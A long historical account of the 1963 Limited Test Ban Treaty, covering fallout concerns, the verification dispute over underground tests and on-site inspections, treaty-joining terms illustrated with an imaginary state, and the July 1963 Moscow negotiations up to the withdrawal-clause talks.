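# The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, drafted by three powers and opened to all states

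## Nuclear testing in 1963 and the words of treaty-making

The Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water is an arms control agreement that the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It is usually called the Limited Test Ban Treaty or the Partial Test Ban Treaty because it does not ban underground tests. The three governments had spent years trying to agree on a comprehensive ban, which would stop all nuclear tests, but failed chiefly because they could not agree on inspections. In July 1963 they negotiated the limited ban in ten days, and they then opened it to every other state. More than a hundred joined, but France, which already had nuclear weapons, and China, which was close to having them, refused.

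### Why states tested

States without nuclear weapons exploded test devices to learn whether their designs worked. States that already had nuclear weapons kept testing to improve their warheads and to measure what an explosion does to ships, buildings and equipment. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025), which covers more than 2,000 explosions since 1945, lists the overwhelming majority under "weapons development" and "weapons effects".

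An arms race lay behind the testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects declassified American papers in which the military argument for testing hardly changes over a decade. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (the agency in charge of American warheads), and senior Pentagon officials held that the United States needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, still maintained that superiority would come "only through an energetic test program in all environments". Soviet generals were pressing their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in the same direction.

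Underground testing was possible but cost more. For most of the period, governments tested in the open air, and the debris drifted beyond their borders.

### Fallout, Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

Fallout is the radioactive debris of an explosion on its way back to the ground. Most of it comes from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms, which leaves behind lighter atoms that are themselves radioactive. Hydrogen bombs add fusion, the joining of light atoms, which supplies much of their power and makes far less of this debris. So the amount of fallout depends on a bomb's fission yield, the share of its power that comes from splitting atoms, more than on its total power. (Engineers measure yield by the weight of TNT that would release the same energy; a megaton is a million tons.)

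Where a bomb's debris lands depends on the height of the explosion. A bomb exploded at ground level sucks up soil or water, and the heavier particles soon drop. UNSCEAR's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, a survey by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, assumes for such a test that half of the least volatile elements fall close to the site and another quarter up to several thousand kilometres downwind. For volatile ones, such as strontium-90 and iodine-131, about half falls in those two zones combined. The rest disperses through the wider atmosphere, as does all the debris of an airburst. The committee counts an explosion as an airburst if its height in metres is at least 55 × Y^0.4, where Y is the yield in kilotons, or roughly 870 metres for a one-megaton bomb.

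The size of an explosion also affects when and where its fallout lands. The small explosions at the American test site in Nevada left their clouds in the lower atmosphere, according to the CDC, the American public health agency, and the fallout came down within days. Much of it was iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. A bomb of several megatons lifts its debris into the stratosphere, above the rain, and the debris returns over months and years across a hemisphere. UNSCEAR's measurements of strontium-90 show the delay. In 1958, a year of very heavy testing, about 23 petabecquerels (a measure of radioactivity) reached the ground in the northern hemisphere. In 1959, when nobody tested, the figure was 39. The highest value in the record, 97, came in 1963, although the last big series of explosions had ended the previous December. Strontium-90 has a half-life of nearly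 29 years, and because it behaves chemically like calcium, it passes through milk into bone.

One American test made all this a public matter. The Bravo shot at Bikini atoll, in the Pacific, took place on 1 March 1954 local time (28 February Greenwich time). Its designers expected about eight megatons and got about fifteen, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* recounts, and dangerous fallout covered a far larger area than they had forecast. Bravo was also a dirty test, because it exploded at the surface and nine of its fifteen megatons came from fission. The largest bomb in history, a 50-megaton Soviet device exploded high in the air in October 1961, had a fission yield of only 1.5 megatons because its builders had taken special measures to keep it low.

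The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Its crew and the people of a nearby atoll developed radiation sickness. One of the fishermen died, and Burr and Montford write that radiation certainly played a role in his death. In a separate accident, radioactive rain from a Soviet hydrogen bomb test fell on Japan.

The Atomic Energy Commission denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, while its own internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Few people outside the government believed the denial for long. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, strongly supported a test ban. President Dwight Eisenhower had his own doubts, and complained to his advisers two months after Bravo that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." The United Nations General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions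 on the issue. Sir Michael Wright, a British delegate to the test-ban talks in Geneva, recalled in Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty* (1973), a collection for the treaty's tenth anniversary, that the public sent tens of thousands of letters, including one from a writer who complained that the elk had become too radioactive to eat.

How much harm the fallout did is still uncertain. The CDC estimates that the average American received about 0.7 millisieverts from the large tests abroad, which equals two or three years of external exposure to natural background radiation. That is a small dose for one person, but the harm may add up across a whole population. Burr and Montford cite a tentative 2001 finding from the CDC and the National Cancer Institute that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Scientists still disagree about the effect of such low doses.

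### Who had tested by July 1963

Four states had exploded nuclear devices when the negotiators met in Moscow. The dates of first tests in the table come from the Arms Control Association. The atmospheric counts come from UNSCEAR and exclude the two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan. The underground counts are sums from the yearly table in *Nuclear arms control and non-proliferation* and run to the end of 1962.

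| State | First test | Tests in the atmosphere | Tests underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 195 | 89 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 219 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 October 1952 | 21 | 2 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 4 | 2 |

The American figure varies by source. UNSCEAR counts 22 safety trials separately from its main list, and the Arms Control Association gives a total of 215 atmospheric tests. The atmospheric column also includes a few explosions at or under the surface of the sea.

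By UNSCEAR's annual figures, 118 of the 439 explosions took place in 1962 alone, and 1961 and 1962 together account for more than three-fifths of the explosive power that the four states had released into the atmosphere. By the end of 1962 the United States had long experience of underground testing, the one kind that the 1963 treaty would leave lawful, and the Soviet Union had almost none. France had moved its tests in the Algerian Sahara underground after its fourth explosion in the air.

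China was the next country to test a nuclear device. Mao Zedong's government had decided on a nuclear programme in the mid-1950s, and American officials knew in the early 1960s that it was close to a bomb. Its first test came on 16 October 1964, less than fifteen months after the Moscow talks. Burr and Montford also count Israel among the states then on the verge of a nuclear capability. At a news conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the bomb in the 1970s, and called this the greatest danger he could see. Many governments without nuclear weapons shared his worry, and Wright remembered that they feared above all a bomb in the hands of a neighbour or rival.

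### What the 1963 treaty bans and permits

Each state that joins promises to carry out no nuclear explosion, for weapons or any other purpose, in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and to prevent any such explosion in places under its jurisdiction or control. It also promises not to cause, encourage or take part in one anywhere else. Underground tests remain lawful if their radioactive debris stays inside the borders of the state that conducts them. A fully contained underground explosion gives off negligible fallout, as the United Nations explains, but one that vents to the surface can release a great deal. The text, which the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964) reproduces in full, does not limit the size or number of underground tests, or the building or keeping of nuclear weapons. It provides for no inspectors.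 Governments rely on their national means of detection, the instruments and intelligence they operate from outside the other side's territory.

### How a state joins

A few legal terms recur throughout the history of the 1963 treaty. They are easiest to learn through the example of Ardenia, an imaginary small republic with no nuclear programme.

On 25 July 1963, negotiators in Moscow initialled the English and Russian texts of the treaty, which settled the wording. The foreign ministers of the three drafting states signed it on 5 August, and it then opened to all other states in Washington, London and Moscow. Ardenia, a hypothetical state that took no part in the drafting, would have had nothing to do until then.

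The treaty was opened to all states on 8 August 1963, though the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* gives 5 August. The treaty itself doesn't give the day, and Kennedy's proclamation of it, the U.S. government's *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in outer space* (1963), has only "thereafter". The U.S. government's official record of who joined, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, gives 8 August, and the first signatures by other states in the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* have the same date.

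Ardenia's ambassador in London signs on 12 August. With this *signature* the government accepts the text and declares that it intends to join. The ban does not bind Ardenia yet, because Article III makes the treaty subject to ratification. Some states signed but never ratified. Algeria signed on 14 August 1963, and neither the British nor the American record lists a ratification. Pakistan signed on the same day but did not ratify until 1988.

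*Ratification* is the formal act by which a signatory binds itself to a treaty. The state's constitution decides who has to agree, and the signed document is called the instrument of ratification. In the United States, the Senate gave its consent on 24 September 1963, by 80 votes to 19, and President Kennedy ratified the treaty on 7 October.

Ardenia's signed instrument has no effect under the treaty until the government hands it to a *depositary*, a government or body that receives such documents, records them and informs the other members. Most treaties have one depositary, but the 1963 treaty has three, the American, British and Soviet governments, which the text calls the Original Parties and to which it gives some special rights. A state may deposit its instrument with more than one of them, and the dates may differ. Indonesia deposited its ratification in Washington in January 1964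 and in London in May. Article III does not settle which date counts in such a case.

Ardenia deposits its instrument in London on 14 January 1964, and the ban binds it from that day. The treaty's *entry into force*, the moment its obligations begin to apply, came earlier, on 10 October 1963, when the three Original Parties deposited their ratifications. Article III required all three of these ratifications and no others, so even ninety others could not have replaced the Soviet one. If Ardenia had deposited its instrument in September, the ban would not have bound it until 10 October.

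States could sign the treaty only until it entered into force on 10 October 1963; Portugal signed the day before. After that, a state joins by *accession*, a single step with the same legal effect as signature and ratification together. South Africa acceded on 10 October, and Kenya, which became independent only in December 1963, acceded in 1965. Rwanda used both routes. It signed in Washington in September 1963 and ratified there in December, but it had not signed in London, so the British recorded an accession in October.

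Ardenia could also have stayed out of the treaty, and few would have minded, since it had nothing to test. A *holdout* is a state that is able to do what a treaty bans and refuses to join, so the treaty does not bind it. France was already a holdout in August 1963.

### The main dates

- 1958: The Soviet Union announces a halt to its tests on 31 March, and on 22 August the United States and Britain offer to stop for a year. All three go on testing into the autumn. UNSCEAR lists two small Soviet explosions as late as 1 and 3 November, after which the moratorium holds for the three, though France begins testing in 1960.
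- 1 September 1961: The Soviet Union resumes testing. The United States follows underground in the middle of the month and in the atmosphere the next spring.
- 15 to 25 July 1963: American, British and Soviet negotiators meet in Moscow and initial the text on the last day.
- 5 August 1963: Dean Rusk, Andrei Gromyko and Lord Home sign the treaty in Moscow for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Other states can sign from 8 August.
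- 10 October 1963: The three Original Parties deposit their ratifications, and the treaty enters into force.

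## How the talks shrank to three governments and three environments

The test ban began as one item in much larger plans for disarmament. The JFK Library dates the first negotiations to May 1955, when the United Nations Disarmament Commission brought together the United States, Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union. The Soviet plan of that month also called for closing all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese (2003) point out in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that the United States could not accept this because of its commitments in Europe. Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957, but he also wanted to halt the production of weapons material, and the Soviet government refused. Until early 1959, the Americans insisted that a test ban wait for progress on general disarmament.

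### The scientists' conference of 1958

In April 1958, just after the Soviet Union announced a halt to its testing, Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study whether a ban could be policed. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political question, but he agreed in May. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, with scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania on the other.

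Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe a misunderstanding at the start. The Soviet government thought the meeting was a formality on the way to a treaty and sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, with its scientists. The American government thought the purpose of the meeting was to find out whether a treaty was feasible, and the State Department sent three junior observers.

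The experts found explosions in the air and under water fairly easy to detect. An explosion in the air gives off radio waves and a pressure wave and scatters radioactive debris. An explosion under water makes a sound that travels far. But an explosion deep enough underground to contain its debris gives distant observers only seismic waves, vibrations through the earth that earthquakes also produce.

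### Why an underground test could pass for an earthquake

In 1958 scientists accepted only one method, called first motion, for telling underground explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward on all sides, so the fastest seismic waves, called P-waves, should first move the ground up at every distant station. An earthquake is a slip between two masses of rock, which pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. A clear downward first movement therefore marks an earthquake. But if the signal is weak, background vibrations hide the first movement, and the method cannot rule out a test.

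Western scientists also worried that a station's staff could switch a few wires and make an upward movement look like a downward one on the record, so the West would not rely on stations run by the government under suspicion.

The experts then argued about how many stations a ban would need. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the air. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of underground events down to one kiloton. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, plus ten ships. The conference adopted a version with 170 posts. The experts expected this network to detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and to identify 90 percent of underground events of five kilotons or more.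 According to the experts' report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, there would still be 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell from a five-kiloton test.

The experts left open who would run the posts and could not agree on when inspectors should visit the site of a doubtful event. The Western delegates wanted to inspect every such site, while the Soviet delegates wanted an international commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

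All these estimates rested on one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier in September 1957. The United States set off more in October 1958, and in January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviet delegation that the new data showed underground tests were much harder to identify than previously estimated. By the new estimate, the 170 posts would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test.

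Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s seismologists had found the true number to be about zero. Romney had assumed that about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur worldwide each year, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He also overestimated how large an explosion would have to be to produce a given magnitude. His formula equated magnitude 4.75 with about 19 kilotons, but at the main Soviet test site it corresponded to about 2.5 kilotons. Soviet scientists rightly disputed the American numbers at the time. Burr and Montford explain that the error took years to come out because the Air Force kept its work so secret.

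Another American theory did more damage to the talks. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity would make its signal up to 300 times weaker, an effect scientists call decoupling. The Soviet delegates conceded that the theory was sound, but asked why a government that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat on it. Decoupling was very hard to do in practice. One American panel found that hiding a ten-kiloton explosion would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. By 1965 the United States had spent more than $3.2 million on a cavity for a test of just 100 tons without starting construction.

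Still, some of the doubts were reasonable. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton nuclear device in a salt formation in New Mexico, about 350 metres down. Seismologists working from the signals estimated its depth at 130 kilometres, which would have marked it as an earthquake.

### Three governments at Geneva

When diplomats took over from the scientists on 31 October 1958, again in Geneva, only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took part. No other government had tested a nuclear weapon by then. The three had to decide whether to make their moratorium permanent.

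Britain took part in the talks because it had its own bombs and its own tests to give up. Alexander Akalovsky, who interpreted for the American delegation, gave another reason to ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories: the British took part "because they were testing on our sites". That was true later, but in 1958 Britain was still testing on Christmas Island in the Pacific. In August 1958 Eisenhower also made sure that Britain would join the moratorium by agreeing to give Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, the weapon designs he had asked for.

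Macmillan wanted a treaty more than either American president did, and he was ready to accept weaker policing. In March 1962 the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* warned the negotiators in Geneva that the British might use a joint scientific report to argue for national means of detection. James Goodby, who worked on the test ban in Washington, told ADST that when he wanted Kennedy to hear an idea, he passed it to the British embassy, which sent it to London, and Macmillan then put it to Kennedy. Goodby's story flatters himself and should be read with some caution, but other records also show how close the two governments were. When American and Soviet officials arranged private talks in January 1963, Macmillan asked to join them. Kennedy agreed the same day that the two should "stick together on the test ban", according to the U.S. State Department's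 *Editorial Note* on the exchange.

### The quarrel over inspections

The three governments argued longest about on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors would visit the place of a suspected test. At first they disagreed about whether any of them could veto a visit. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the three agree on a fixed number of visits a year, so that nobody would need to vote on them.

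In February 1960 the Americans proposed a ban that would leave out underground tests below seismic magnitude 4.75, which they took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviet government accepted this in March, on condition that all three governments also suspend the smaller tests while their scientists studied how to detect them. Eisenhower was willing to suspend them for a year. The leaders planned to settle the length of the suspension and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

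The two sides then exchanged numbers. The table shows how many inspections per year each side would accept on Soviet territory, according to Burr and Montford and to Richards and Zavales.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 to January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early July 1963 | Number left open | None |

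The American figure of 20 came from a plan to visit one in five of the unidentified events above magnitude 4.75, which officials thought would be enough to deter cheating. By the summer of 1962 a Pentagon research programme, Project VELA, had found far fewer earthquakes in the Soviet Union than the Air Force had assumed. The Americans now expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events of that size a year, fewer than the 20 visits. However, their new draft treaty also covered smaller explosions, and smaller earthquakes are more common.

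At the end of 1962 an agreement looked close. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December to offer two or three inspections. He said that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would settle for two to four. Dean denied it and his interpreter backed him, but there is no American record of the conversation. In his reply of 28 December, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), Kennedy said he was encouraged. He was willing to consider six inspections, and he authorised William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, to go down to five. Foster never used that authority because the Soviet negotiators would not go above three.

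Goodby, who took part in those talks, told ADST that the Americans wanted to settle first what inspectors could do on a visit, since a few thorough inspections might have satisfied the Senate. The Soviet side refused to discuss this. Most of the American team thought the Senate would reject a treaty with only three inspections, and some doubted it would accept any comprehensive ban.

Khrushchev objected that inspectors would be spies, and he had some grounds for this. Eisenhower had said in 1959 that it was important to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and in the autumn of 1962 the KGB caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had been passing military secrets to the West. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would also have found out how weak the Soviet Union was. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer.

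### Seventeen delegations and an empty chair

The three-power talks in Geneva ended in January 1962 without a joint statement. By then the Soviet Union and the United States had agreed on a larger body, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, to negotiate all kinds of disarmament. It had five members from NATO, five from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and eight that belonged to neither: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt's name at the time). Thomas Pickering, a junior member of the American delegation, remembered that China had no seat because the Americans would not accept the government in Beijing and the Soviets would not accept the one in Taipei.

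France had a seat at the conference but never used it. The United Nations' *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (1962) lists 17 countries as present at the opening on 14 March 1962. The chairmanship changed daily, and Robert Martin, another American delegate, recalled that the French nameplate moved round the table with nobody behind it.

A week after the opening, the committee handed the test ban to a subcommittee of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The three resumed their old dispute, but now they had to report to 14 other governments. On 16 April the eight countries outside the alliances proposed a compromise. Existing national observation posts, and new ones if necessary, would watch for tests, and a small commission of scientists would study the data. If the scientists couldn't tell what an event was, they would ask the government concerned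 for the facts, and that government "could invite" them to visit the site.

The eight countries never made clear whether a government could refuse a visit. The Soviet government accepted the plan within three days as a basis for negotiation and took it to mean that visits would be voluntary. The Americans and the British accepted it only as "one of the bases". In a May cable, published by the U.S. State Department as *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, the American delegation told Washington that it had been "creating impression that we too are seriously exploring" the plan and had "carefully hedged" everything it said to give nothing away.

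### A ban that needed no inspectors

While the governments argued about inspections, a ban without them was already on offer. The three-environment ban covered tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that outsiders could confuse with a natural event. Debris from an explosion in the air drifts across borders, where other governments can collect it. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the scientists calculated in 1958 that posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could detect a one-kiloton explosion up to ten kilometres high by sampling fallout 5 to 20 days later. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, American acoustic sensors registered the first explosion almost at once.

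Verification was weakest in space. An American panel under Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, concluded in 1962 that tests in space or in inland waters would be difficult to detect. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, later recalled that officers had warned him of possible Soviet tests behind the moon. The governments that favoured a limited ban were willing to take that risk.

Eisenhower made the first offer on 13 April 1959, proposing a ban on tests under water and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. Khrushchev rejected it because it would let the Americans go on testing underground and in space. Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests on 3 September 1961, two days after the new Soviet test series began, and Khrushchev turned them down on 9 September. On 28 November the Soviet Union made a similar offer. Its draft banned tests in all three environments,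 relied on national means of detection, was open to every state and named France as one of the four founding parties. It also required a halt to underground tests until the parties agreed on how to control them, with no inspections in the meantime. The Americans and the British refused.

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain put two drafts before the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee and told the Soviet delegation to choose. One was a comprehensive ban with inspections. The other, written mostly by Goodby and Pickering, banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but allowed underground tests and required no inspectors. It also banned any test that spread debris beyond the testing state's borders, so that nobody could cover a surface explosion with a little earth and call it underground. The Soviet government rejected the first draft because of the inspections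 and the second because it permitted underground tests.

By August 1962 the Soviet draft for a limited ban differed from the Western one mainly in requiring a halt to underground tests. That clause mattered a great deal because the United States had far more experience of testing underground. McNamara had advised Kennedy that summer that a ban confined to the atmosphere would let the United States go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Timing may also explain the Soviet refusals, since the Soviet Union had just begun a large series of tests in the air in both 1961 and 1962 and had finished them by the summer of 1963.

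### Letters and speeches, spring and summer 1963

After the talks on the number of on-site inspections failed in January 1963, Kennedy and Macmillan kept writing to Khrushchev in secret. In April, a joint letter from the two proposed that senior representatives meet him in Moscow. Macmillan had been pressing for such approaches for over a year. Khrushchev accepted, which moved the test ban from the Geneva committee to much higher-level talks among three governments.

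Kennedy announced the meeting on 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington. He called on Americans to rethink their attitude to the Soviet Union and to peace, and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. He still described the aim of the talks as a comprehensive ban. The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech and let newspapers print it. Khrushchev later told the American envoy that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. Goodby thought the promise on atmospheric tests reassured Khrushchev, who felt the Americans had misled him about the number of inspections.

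Khrushchev answered on 2 July in East Berlin. He again accused the West of using inspections for spying and proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time, he did not also ask for a halt to underground tests. The next day American officials said they would accept such a ban, although Kennedy's envoy would first try for a comprehensive one.

### What the small table achieved and what the large one contributed

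The three governments had negotiated in Geneva for more than three years and failed, and their 1962 subcommittee, which met 18 times by the end of May, failed as well, so the small number of governments does not by itself explain the agreement. In 1963, however, the leaders were dealing with one another directly and privately, and Khrushchev gave up the one demand that still separated the two sides on a limited ban. In Geneva, delegates had defended fixed positions and reported home, whereas the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, wanted the envoy to Moscow to be able to conclude a treaty "on the spot".

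It also helped that the three governments could deal with the other governments later. On 9 July, six days before the envoys were to meet Khrushchev, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wondered at a White House meeting whether to consult the French.

The larger committee contributed more than its failure suggests. It had the Western draft of August 1962 before it for almost a year, and that draft became the basis of the treaty. The committee didn't write the draft, which Goodby says went through five versions with the British before the Pentagon saw it. The eight countries outside the alliances had more influence on the comprehensive draft. Its scientific commission was much like the one they had suggested, and seven of the 15 seats were for states like theirs. A delegate at the United Nations said that their compromise had "unfrozen the situation", even if the nuclear powers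 had not used it as the eight intended.

Committee members also came to understand the dispute through their work. Martin recalled that many delegates from outside the alliances arrived expecting a treaty within six to eight weeks. The abler ones soon saw how hard the details were, and most became expert enough to make useful suggestions. By the time the three powers asked other states to sign, these governments had spent more than a year on the problem of underground tests and knew why the treaty did not ban them.

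## What was traded in Moscow, 15 to 25 July 1963

Kennedy's negotiator at the Moscow talks was W. Averell Harriman, an under secretary of state who had first come to the Kremlin in 1941 to discuss with Stalin how to win the war. Macmillan sent Lord Hailsham, a lawyer who was his minister for science. Khrushchev received the two men on the first day and then left most of the work to his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Harriman's delegation cabled Washington long accounts of the meetings that paraphrase all three negotiators. Because Americans wrote them, the accounts tend to show the American arguments in a favorable light.

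### What Britain agreed to in advance

Harriman stopped in London on 12 July, and Macmillan asked him to stay behind after lunch. Harriman (1963) reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* that the prime minister agreed to instruct Hailsham to support the American position on any point of disagreement. They discussed the example of a Soviet request for a halt to underground tests, which had divided the two sides in 1962. Macmillan also agreed that Harriman should raise China with Khrushchev alone, and suggested he do the same with Laos and Cuba.

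That morning Hailsham had raised questions about the Western draft of August 1962, which Harriman insisted on presenting in Moscow. But Hailsham acknowledged that his instructions were to accept whatever three-environment ban the Americans and Soviets agreed on, so only those two governments were likely to hold up a treaty.

Harriman also agreed on the order of business with Lord Home, the foreign secretary. The test ban would come first, then an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and last a non-aggression pact between the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Khrushchev had linked this pact to the test ban in his Berlin speech of 2 July.

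### The first afternoon

Khrushchev met the envoys for more than three hours on 15 July. He wanted to discuss a test ban, a nonaggression pact, disarmament and a German peace treaty. He withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections a year. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev would sign a comprehensive ban only if it involved no inspectors. Khrushchev would still allow "black boxes", sealed instruments that would record tremors on Soviet soil.

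Harriman assured Khrushchev that the Americans did not want to use inspections for spying. Khrushchev replied that this reminded him of a cat that promised to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev said it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

Each Western delegation had brought two scientists, and Harriman proposed that they meet their Soviet colleagues to discuss the underground problem again. Khrushchev saw no need for a meeting if the treaty did not cover underground tests. In a cable quoted by the U.S. State Department, Harriman wrote that there was "obviously no use arguing point". He and Hailsham stated for the record that their governments preferred a comprehensive ban and would accept the limited one as a first step. Neither side made a new concession that afternoon, because both had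 said at the start of July that they were ready for the limited ban.

Khrushchev then handed over Soviet drafts of the ban and the pact, and asked whether his visitors wanted to read them or sign them first. Harriman gave him the Western draft of August 1962, which was longer and, he said, more imposing.

### France leaves the text

The new Soviet draft named France as a party, as the one of November 1961 had done. Hailsham objected that France had no representative at the talks and that he did not see how to secure its signature. Harriman said it would be very embarrassing for the Americans to discuss the document without the French, and that he would rather talk to them later.

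Khrushchev gave way in the same conversation. He agreed that it would be tactless to settle the matter in France's absence. He said he had mentioned France only to draw attention to a nuclear power allied to the other two, and he did not make its signature a condition. But he reserved his position in case France stayed out. When Hailsham asked what that meant, Khrushchev would say only that it depended partly on whether France tested underground or in the air. He promised that the treaty itself would contain no such reservation.

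In return, the two Western governments agreed to try to persuade France, but both envoys refused to guarantee the result. On 16 July Gromyko repeated that his government would have to examine the situation if France went on testing. Harriman replied, according to his *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, that Washington had a similar worry about China. Hailsham drew the legal conclusion that governments with such worries should write down in advance how a party could leave the treaty.

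The question of France remained open until the end of the talks. Gromyko said on 22 July that his government might issue a formal statement about France, and added in private that it would do so before the treaty entered into force. The next day Kennedy and his advisers discussed how to avoid a dispute if President Charles de Gaulle announced a refusal at his upcoming press conference. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, they told Harriman to urge the Soviet side not to comment, because if it did, Washington would have to say something similar about China.

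### Peaceful explosions for a right to withdraw

Gromyko accepted much of the Western draft at the first working session, on 16 July. He had no objection to banning underground explosions that spread debris abroad, or to the promise not to help other states test. He also agreed that no amendment could pass without the consent of all three drafting governments. He asked the West to drop two articles, one that allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes and one that allowed a party to withdraw. He said both would make the treaty look weaker to the public.

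Some Americans hoped to use nuclear explosives for engineering, such as digging canals. The Western article would have allowed such explosions if all three Original Parties consented, or under a more elaborate procedure that the Americans had not yet presented. Hailsham pointed out that the Soviet draft banned only weapon tests and so left peaceful explosions uncontrolled. Gromyko replied that a state could carry them out underground. Hailsham doubted this, because a big engineering blast would break through the surface.

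The withdrawal article mattered more to Harriman. Two-thirds of the Senate had to approve the treaty, and he wanted the United States to be able to resume testing if China got the bomb. He told Gromyko that Washington would feel differently about the article if the Soviet Union could assure it that China would join within a reasonable time, but Gromyko could not give that assurance. Hailsham sympathised with the Soviet dislike of discussing "divorce in entering marriage", but thought a clause with a notice period was safer than a sudden departure.

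In a telegram of 16 July, Washington approved Harriman's plan to give up the peaceful-uses clause in exchange for an adequate withdrawal clause, according to the State Department's notes to his *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. If the peaceful-uses clause was dropped, he was to make sure that the ban also covered peaceful explosions.

On 17 July Harriman suggested calling the withdrawal article a "duration clause", which sounded more positive. Gromyko asked whether the Senate might really object to a treaty without one. Harriman called that an understatement and said approval might be impossible, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. Harriman thought the United States could drop the article on peaceful explosions if Gromyko accepted one on withdrawal. He cabled that night that Gromyko's tone left little doubt that he would take the deal.

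The negotiators still had to agree on the wording of the withdrawal clause. On 18 July Gromyko proposed letting a state leave because of "extraordinary circumstances", without specifying what kind. George Ball, a senior State Department official, told colleagues in Washington that senators would consider a treaty with such a clause illusory. Rusk, in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, advised Harriman to "sit tight", because the Soviet version would allow any party to cancel on 90 days' notice for any reason.

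Harriman insisted on 19 July that only a nuclear explosion in one of the banned environments should justify withdrawal, and he wanted a time limit so that nobody could cite an old explosion. Gromyko objected that this singled out a possible violator, and that a sovereign state could leave in any case. Harriman reacted sharply and hinted that the talks might break down over the point. According to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, Hailsham asked at the end of the session whether Gromyko would object to any mention of a nuclear event, even one that did not imply a violation. "Yes, indeed!" Gromyko answered. He preferred broader language that would cover explosions without naming them, and said that everyone would understand what it meant.

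Gromyko came back the next morning, a Saturday, with a phrase that limited the circumstances to those "related to the contents of the treaty". Senior officials discussed the treaty in Washington on Sunday. John McCone, the head of the CIA, found this kind of clause acceptable but was more worried about peaceful explosions. In his *Memorandum for the Record* (State Department, 1963), he predicted that banning them would almost certainly turn the Atomic Energy Commission against the treaty, and he asked for some way to reopen the subject later.

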